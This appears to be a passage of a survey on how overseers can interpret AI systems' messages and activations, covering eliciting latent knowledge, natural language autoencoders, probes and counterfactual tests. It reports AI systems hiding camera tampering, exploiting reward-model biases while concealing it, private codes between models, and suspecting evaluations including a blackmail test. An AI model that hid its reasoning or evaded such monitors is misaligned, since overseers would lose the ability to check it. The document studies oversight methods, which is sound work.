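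The standard is demanding because the learner must never make a mistake in any context, however large the numbers. If *n* can't exceed a million, the learner can find everything it needs to know about M with about 20 questions, because each can halve the remaining range. The paper doesn't claim to prove anything about natural languages, though it predicts a similar result for them. Its learner also has less evidence than many current models, which receive rewards for code that runs correctly and for answers that a program can check.

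### Translation without parallel texts

Meaning is more likely to be recoverable if the translator already knows what the people or animals are likely to talk about. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask whether a program could translate the sounds of sperm whales without examples of correct translations. They define a correct translation as one that a hypothetical mermaid fluent in both languages would give, so they assume that there is a fact about which translation is correct, which Quine denied.

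Their method considers a family of possible translators. A language model estimates the probability ρ(*y*) that *y* is a plausible translation of something a whale might say. The method then chooses the translator *f* that minimises

Σ log [1 / ρ(f(xᵢ))]

over the recorded messages *x*ᵢ. In other words, it looks for the translator that makes the whole collection most plausible.

Three Welsh sentences illustrate how a reader might recover meaning without a shared language: "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". The reader has some English sentences about what sea creatures eat, including "sharks eat sharks", "sharks eat salmon" and "salmon eat herring". "Bwytaodd" occurs in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only "siarc" occurs twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in English, so it probably means "shark". "Eog" is then likely to mean "salmon",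 and "bennog" "herring".

In their model of this situation, each language describes a network of facts. The target language covers *n* things, the source language covers *r* of them, and there are on average *d* facts about each thing in the target language. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the two networks agree. Given *m* source sentences, the translator's error rate is, with at least 99 per cent probability, no more than a constant times

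(log n) / (α² d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m).

The second term shrinks as the reader collects more sentences, but the first doesn't, because two things with similar connections may remain impossible to tell apart. A richer language or more common ground reduces the first term. If α falls by half, *d* must be four times as large to compensate. In simulations with small artificial languages, the method translated the more complex ones more accurately.

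This method would work poorly on the four-symbol code for computing jobs. A reader with a million reports could guess from how often each symbol appears which one means "running" and which means "paused". The other two states each occur 2 per cent of the time, so no number of reports would separate them by frequency. The reader would also need to know how the states are connected, such as which one usually comes before a restart.

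A second model makes no assumptions about the structure of the source language. Instead, it relies on "common nonsense", which is text that would be absurd in either language. If α is now the fraction of possible texts that both exclude, |Θ| the number of possible translators and |T| the size of the source language, the error is at most a constant times

ln |Θ| / (α min(m, |T|)).

Again, a larger language helps, and so does a simpler family of translators. Both models are deliberately artificial and make strong assumptions about the target language.

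Like Davidson's principle of charity, the method favours interpretations that the reader already finds plausible. This could be a weakness when the sender is an AI system, because an overseer particularly needs to understand messages about unexpected things. The method could still translate a word correctly in a surprising sentence if the word has many ordinary uses, but a word that the system uses only when something strange is happening has no ordinary uses from which to infer its meaning.

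### Eliciting latent knowledge

Sometimes the reader has plenty of examples in plain English but can't check the cases that matter. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the system follows a given plan. The system then carries out a plan whose forecast video looks good to human reviewers.

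A plan might let a thief take the diamond but make the camera falsely show it still on the pedestal. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter, an added component that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer was "no", people could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

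The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer truthfully in hard ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well on those easy cases. One, the direct translator, converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan.

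| What happens | What the camera shows | Label in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | None | "No" | "Yes" |

More labels of the same kind can't distinguish a direct translator, which answers from the AI's internal representation of the world, from a human simulator, which predicts what a person would answer. If people mislabel some cases, training will favour the human simulator because it reproduces their mistakes.

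In the terms of goal-oriented communication, human judgement is a viable test here but not a safe one. Opening the vault would be a safe test, but it would reveal a theft only after the thief had gone. The universal strategy allows for delays and a limited number of failures, and the owner of a single diamond can't accept either. More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors. They are reluctant to rely on sensors, though, because a capable enough system might defeat them all and people would have to keep adding more to protect themselves from their own AI.

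The direct translator may also be harder to learn. The predictor might represent what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". That translation is easy, but others may be much more complicated than predicting what a person would say.

### Proposals and counterexamples

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited proposals for training the direct translator. It received 197 and awarded $274,000. The Center's *ELK prize results* groups most of the proposals into families, and the table lists several of these with the problem the Center found in each.

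| Proposal | Why it might favour the truth | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary when the video stays the same | The human simulator can't distinguish cases that look alike | The reporter varies its answers at random among the possibilities that fit the video |
| Penalise reporters that would be easy to adapt to predict people | The human simulator contains a model of a person | Training finds a scrambled human simulator that is hard to adapt |
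| Penalise large changes in the answer when the predictor's state changes slightly | The human simulator changes its answer abruptly when tampering becomes invisible | A small change in the predictor's state, like adding the word "not", may represent a large change in the world |
| Penalise the use of many parts of the predictor's state | The truth may depend on fewer parts than a person's beliefs do | Sometimes fewer parts are enough to work out what a person would believe |
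| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The human simulator loses details that it needs | The best compression may itself depend on simulating a person |

To see the appeal of the third proposal, suppose a thief puts a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera. Over a series of attempts, the thief gets faster, until the screen goes up between two frames of the video. Almost nothing in the vault differs from the previous attempt, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers, but the human simulator switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there".

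These counterexamples describe ways training could fail but don't show that failure is likely. The Alignment Research Center wants methods that work even in the worst case, so it rejects any method for which it can describe one plausible failure. It is less confident about some counterexamples than others. For compression, it accepts that the bad solution may take too much computation to be practical, and that compression does seem to make a dishonest reporter's task harder.

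Other proposals reward the reporter for answers that are useful to a second AI. In the most common version, the second AI uses the answers to guess the predictor's activations, much as in the training of natural language autoencoders. The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter could pass information through its choice of wording, or through arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check. Some entrants proposed removing information from the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent. The reporter might still pass information through details that nothing else determines, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

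Dingeto's small autoencoders developed similar private codes in 2026. Some researchers working with autoencoders check answers against a source text, but the vault has no useful equivalent because the video people can see is misleading.

Lang and Forré's method of correcting for evaluators' false beliefs works on the labels instead. To use it here, the learner would have to know or model what people believed when they judged each video.

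Even a reporter that reads the predictor's state accurately might read the wrong part of it. *two challenges for elk* points out that a system's beliefs are difficult to distinguish from its other representations. To forecast a robbery, for example, a predictor may have to represent both what the guard thinks is happening and what is really happening. A reporter that mistook the guard's view for the facts would give a false answer drawn from the predictor's state.

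## Tests of what a message means

An overseer who can't read an AI system's internal state can still test a translation of it. Most of the evidence comes from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), in which one model describes an internal state in words and a second model reconstructs the state from the description. Researchers have tested whether a reader of the descriptions can pick out the true account from among false ones, and whether a different reader gets the same meaning from them. They have also edited the descriptions to see whether the system's behaviour changes as expected, and compared them with facts they knew from another source. If the two models share a private code, the reconstruction score won't reveal it, but each of these tests can reveal at least some such codes.

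### Choosing the true account

Denamganaï built line-ups from about 100 real conversations between people and chatbots. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of four aspects, such as the topic or what the user did. The same model then changed one or two claims in each account to produce up to eight false versions. One false version, for example, changed a "reality-shifting" adventure to a "time-traveling" one. A false version stayed in the line-up only if its new words didn't occur in the conversation and a judge that had read the conversation preferred the true account.

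Two monitored models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, processed the conversations. Each model's released NLA described one activation from near the end of each conversation, and various readers used the descriptions to rank the accounts. Qwen had usable line-ups for 96 conversations and Gemma for 93.

A reader's raw score is the share of rivals that it ranks below the true account, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, but a reader can do better than this without any evidence, because an edited sentence may sound less natural than the original. Denamganaï therefore ran each reader a second time with evidence from a different conversation. If *A* is the score with the right evidence and *F* is the score with the wrong evidence, then

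gain = (A − F) / (1 − F).

The gain is 0 if the evidence doesn't help and 100 per cent if it makes the reader perfect. A language-model judge scored 0.615 when it read Qwen's NLA descriptions of the conversation being tested and 0.563 when it read descriptions of other conversations. Its gain was 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or about 12 per cent. The judge names one account and leaves the rest tied, so if every line-up had eight rivals, these scores would mean it picked the true account about 32 per cent of the time with the matching description and 22 per cent with a description of another conversation.

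The table shows gains for the Qwen conversations. In the last column, a paraphrase replaces the true account while the rivals stay the same.

| Reader | Evidence | Gain, original wording | Gain, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | Transcript | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language-model judge | NLA description | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen's own rebuilding model | NLA description | 17.8% | 2.0% |
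| Gemma's rebuilding model | NLA description | 18.1% | 7.3% |
| Linear probe | Activation | 17.3% | 4.9% |

With Gemma's descriptions, the judge's gain was about 25 per cent. Inattention doesn't explain these low figures, because the judge's score rose to 0.976 when Denamganaï added the same nonsense word to the description and the true account.

The descriptions were much more useful in an easier test, where each false account was a true account of a different conversation. The judge scored 0.857 with Qwen's descriptions, a gain of 73 per cent. A rough summary is enough to tell a conversation about trademarks from one about poetry, but it may not distinguish trademarks from copyright.

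Some of the detail may already be missing from the activation. The linear probe in the table is a simple formula fitted to estimate a numerical summary of the conversation from the activation. Its gain was about as small as those of the readers of NLA text. The exact summary would have given a gain of 81 per cent, so the format of the summary was not the main obstacle. Even a better describing model might therefore be unable to recover these details from the same activation.

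Even a perfect result would show only that the descriptions preserved facts an overseer could have read in the transcript. The choice of rivals also determines which distinctions the test covers, as the choice of distractors does in a referential game. In practice, an overseer often has a single account and must decide whether to believe it. That requires a cut-off that works across conversations, which a good ranking within each conversation doesn't provide.

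### Changing the reader

A description could contain a lot of information in a code that only a model trained with its writer can decode. Denamganaï looked for such codes by using the rebuilding models as readers. Each turned the NLA's description and the candidate accounts into activations, then selected the account whose activation was closest in direction to the description's. Qwen's rebuilding model had been trained with the model that wrote Qwen's descriptions, while Gemma's had not.

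With the original wording, Qwen's and Gemma's rebuilding models gained almost equally from Qwen's descriptions, so the test found no private code that helped Qwen's own model. But Gemma's rebuilding model gained 12.2 percentage points more from Gemma's descriptions than Qwen's rebuilding model did, which suggests that Gemma's describing and rebuilding models shared conventions that an outside reader missed.

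Paraphrasing the true account changed both results. The rebuilding models' gains from Qwen's descriptions fell to levels the experiment couldn't distinguish from zero. The models had apparently been matching the account's wording instead of its claims. The language-model judge kept its small gain, although the difference between the judge and the other readers was not statistically significant. With Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own rebuilding model now did 18 points worse than Qwen's, because it scored lower with the right descriptions than with the wrong ones. Denamganaï has no explanation for this.

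The paraphrase test also shows why the raw score can mislead. Gemma's rebuilding model scored 0.721 on the paraphrased line-ups for Qwen, the highest of any reader without the transcript. But it still scored 0.699 with descriptions of the wrong conversations, so nearly all of its score came from differences in wording between the paraphrase and the rivals.

The clearest evidence of private codes is still the reader swap in Dingeto's toy NLAs. Many false claims lost their effect on the new reader but true ones did not, so the new reader was not simply weaker. The result was nearly the same when the new reader had learned from descriptions with different phrasing and fact order, so the codes were specific to the original pair and not a side effect of the sentence templates.

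Swapping readers can reveal only the conventions that the two readers don't share. Two rebuilding models with similar training might both interpret a word in a way that no person would. The steganographic gap has the same limitation. A description can also pass the test without being informative. Qwen's NLA passed the test on the original wording, but its descriptions still barely separated true accounts from close false ones.

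### Editing a description

If a description correctly reports something that the monitored model is using, changing the description and rebuilding the activation should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a rhyme. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the second line. The test had four steps:

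1. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description.
2. The rebuilding model turned the original and edited descriptions into activations.
3. The researchers subtracted the original version from the edited one to get a difference, Δ.
4. They added Δ to the model's real activation *h* at the line break and let the model continue.

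The change to the activation was

h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖,

where α sets its strength. Once α reached 0.5, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the other lines were partly incoherent, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

A stricter version replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, where the NLA was trained at the layer that earlier work had linked to planning rhymes.

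Editing a description can reveal swapped meanings that leave the reconstruction score unchanged. Suppose an NLA describes every approval as "refused" and every refusal as "approved". An overseer who changes "refused" to "approved" in a description would then push the model from approving a request to refusing it, the opposite of what the overseer expected.

A successful edit doesn't prove that the model was already using the information in the original description. Adding a representation of a mouse could make the word "mouse" more likely even if the model had never planned to write "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried an edit that didn't name the new answer. They gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt indicating that even numbers would earn a reward, followed by a user request for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description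 of one activation made odd answers more common, and did so more effectively than adding a random direction. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, ran a larger experiment with Concept Lens, a different way of reading activations that compares an activation with representations of candidate phrases. They used prompts that depend on an unstated concept. For example, naming the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light requires the concept of a black hole. In 2,400 trials on each of five models, they replaced the unstated concept in the activation with the one that a partner prompt required. The partner prompt's answer then appeared among the model's ten most likely answers in 28 to 61 per cent of trials,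 depending on the model and the version of the method, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for random directions of the same size.

Gong and colleagues also removed the original concept without adding another. The original answer then stayed in the top ten in only 30 to 43 per cent of trials, compared with 90 to 97 per cent when they added a random direction instead. Adding a random direction isn't an exact control for removing a concept. But because the removal didn't promote any particular new answer, this result is better evidence that the models had been using the original concept.

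### Comparing with known facts

Researchers can sometimes establish a fact about a model's processing by running the model again. Denamganaï gave the two monitored models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a piece of grading code, and had them answer without a chain of thought. Denamganaï also ran each question without the hint. Suppose a model answers B without a hint. If it switches to D when the hint points to D, the hint caused its answer. If the hint points to B and the model stays with B, the hint made no difference. The transcripts with hints look alike in both cases, since each contains a hint pointing to a letter and the model's answer with that letter.

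The hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option. A reader who knew the correct answers could therefore say that the hint had changed the answer whenever it pointed to a wrong option, and would score 0.82 on one set of questions without knowing anything about the model. Denamganaï removed this shortcut by also scoring readers on cases where every hint pointed to a wrong option.

No reader of the NLA descriptions had a gain above 8 per cent, and none of the roughly 1,100 descriptions mentioned a hint. Yet the activations did contain relevant information, because a linear probe trained to detect whether the hint caused the answer ranked a case where it did above one where it didn't in 72 to 87 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and the set of questions. The NLAs described only one position in each prompt, so descriptions of other positions might have mentioned the hint.

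Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B. The model saw 30 questions with a symbol next to each correct option, then one with the symbol next to a wrong option. A judge read the NLA's description and estimated whether the symbol had caused the model's mistake. The judge's performance stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of NLA training, and giving the NLA more layers and positions to read didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe succeeded, which makes this explanation less convincing for hints, although the two experiments used different models.

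*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examined unplanned behaviour instead of planted hints. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. They collected many such edits and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which ones would change a model's behaviour. Claude always saw the transcript and could sometimes also use an NLA or one of two other tools for reading activations.

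None of the tools improved predictions overall for either monitored model, and replacing the predictor with models from OpenAI and Google gave the same result. The tools improved some answers but misled the predictor on others. For edits that changed behaviour, the NLA's text usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but it stated that one caused the other only 0.6 per cent of the time. A reader could easily mistake such a list of relevant topics for an explanation.

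NLAs have done better at finding motives that researchers planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from invented documents about an Oxford study. The documents claimed that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, had 52 biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor passed if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

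With an NLA, the auditor could pass without access to training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, it asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and found descriptions that referred to known biases in reward models. Sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into many labelled components, revealed individual biases but not the motive behind them. The NLA also helped when the auditor could search all the training data, but not when the auditor could search only the pretraining text, where the invented documents were easy to find. An NLA trained at a later layer did not produce terms related to reward models.

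This NLA began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already reflected the invented documents. A correct description might have come partly from the NLA's memory of them instead of from the activation. Such a description would still help an auditor find a planted motive, but this possibility weakens the evidence that the NLA was reading the motive from the activation.

The training data provided one confirmation from outside the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language, often before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested this. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training examples, and they later found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the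 original language.

### When longer training hurts

Bazzani and Mossing also tested for information that a model has but can't readily report. They asked Qwen3-8B when an old book was written, what a student essay writer's native language was, or how old a blogger was. With almost every phrasing of the question, it answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the original text, so the descriptions had made the information easier for the model to use. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a more capable overseer might gain less from the NLA.

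After the first 100 rounds of training, the descriptions became less useful for dating books and less likely to name a plausible method behind the model's answer to a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace details useful to an auditor with details that help reconstruction more. On other tasks, such as revealing a secret word that researchers had trained a model to hide, the descriptions kept improving for most of the training.

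When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims, largely by becoming vague. One described an announcement about a Korean language programme as an academic event "likely" in a university setting. Such a description can pass a fact check but would be little help in picking out the announcement from among other texts. Applying the reward only near the end of training also made claims more accurate, with much less vagueness.

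### Making the monitored model easier to check

Dingeto's proposal of July 2026, to train the monitored model together with small predictors that read chosen facts from its activations, also lets a separate probe check what an NLA writes about those facts. Training minimises

L_text + w L_facts,

where L_text is the model's error in predicting text, L_facts is the predictors' error and *w* sets how much the second matters. Researchers then fit a new probe after training, because the original predictors might have developed conventions of their own with the model.

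On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the new probe ranked a true claim in an NLA's description above a false one 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent when the model was trained without the added predictors. Dingeto then simulated an adversary that replaced a true word with a false one, choosing the word that lowered the reconstruction score least. This removed about 87 per cent of the usual penalty for a false word. The probe still ranked the true claim higher 95 per cent of the time on the model trained with the added predictors, but only 51 per cent of the time on the model trained without them, which is about the same as guessing.

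For words outside the chosen set, the probe did no better than one fitted to the ordinary model. Making 64 words readable had little effect on text prediction, but making 512 readable made it noticeably worse. The facts became harder to read within a few hundred steps of further training unless the added predictors kept training too.

A fact that a probe can read also does not necessarily influence what the model does. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen facts, behaviour barely changed. A model could therefore store a fact where a probe can verify it but base its decisions on something else.

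Karvonen and colleagues instead trained models to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter their own behaviour. The training improved their predictions about behaviour and prompts that were not in the training data, including questions with hints. An overseer can check such a prediction by changing the prompt and running the model again.

### Plans and intentions

All of these tests are strongest where researchers can already establish the truth. They can read a transcript to see what a conversation was about, or run the model a second time to see whether a hint changed its answer. Denamganaï points out that there is no such counterfactual run for claims about what a model plans or intends. Overseers most need a reliable translation for these claims, and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge arises because no one can label them with confidence. The rhyme is an exception, because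 the plan concerned the next line and the researchers could see at once whether their edit had changed it. An intention to behave differently after deployment would be harder to test.

When researchers cannot check a description of a hidden state directly, they can change something that should affect the state and see whether the description changes too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this to study whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They sampled 50 positions in each response and counted the response as suspicious if any description indicated that the model was aware of being evaluated. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as suspicious, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5 per cent in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never expressed suspicion in its text.

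Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. Adding a representation of being tested to the model's activations raised it, and subtracting that representation lowered it. We would expect these changes if the descriptions track a belief about being tested. But making the prompts more realistic also changes their text, so descriptions that only summarised the text could change in the same way. Adding the representation shows that the NLA can detect one that researchers put there, but this is weaker evidence about suspicions that arise naturally.

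In an evaluation that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, the model's own statements provided a partial check on the NLA's descriptions. The model said it suspected a test more often than the descriptions indicated, and even descriptions of positions next to such a statement didn't mention the suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use how often the descriptions indicate suspicion to compare evaluations, and don't treat it as the probability that the model believes it is being tested.

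Denamganaï proposes creating the hidden state deliberately. Researchers could alter a model's activations while keeping the transcript the same, producing two internal states that look identical in the transcript. Anyone who used the descriptions to tell the two states apart better than chance would have to be relying on information from the activations. The researchers would first need independent evidence that they had created the intended state, such as how the model continues the conversation. A model that learns a bad intention through training would be a more realistic test, but it would be harder to establish exactly what the model had learned.
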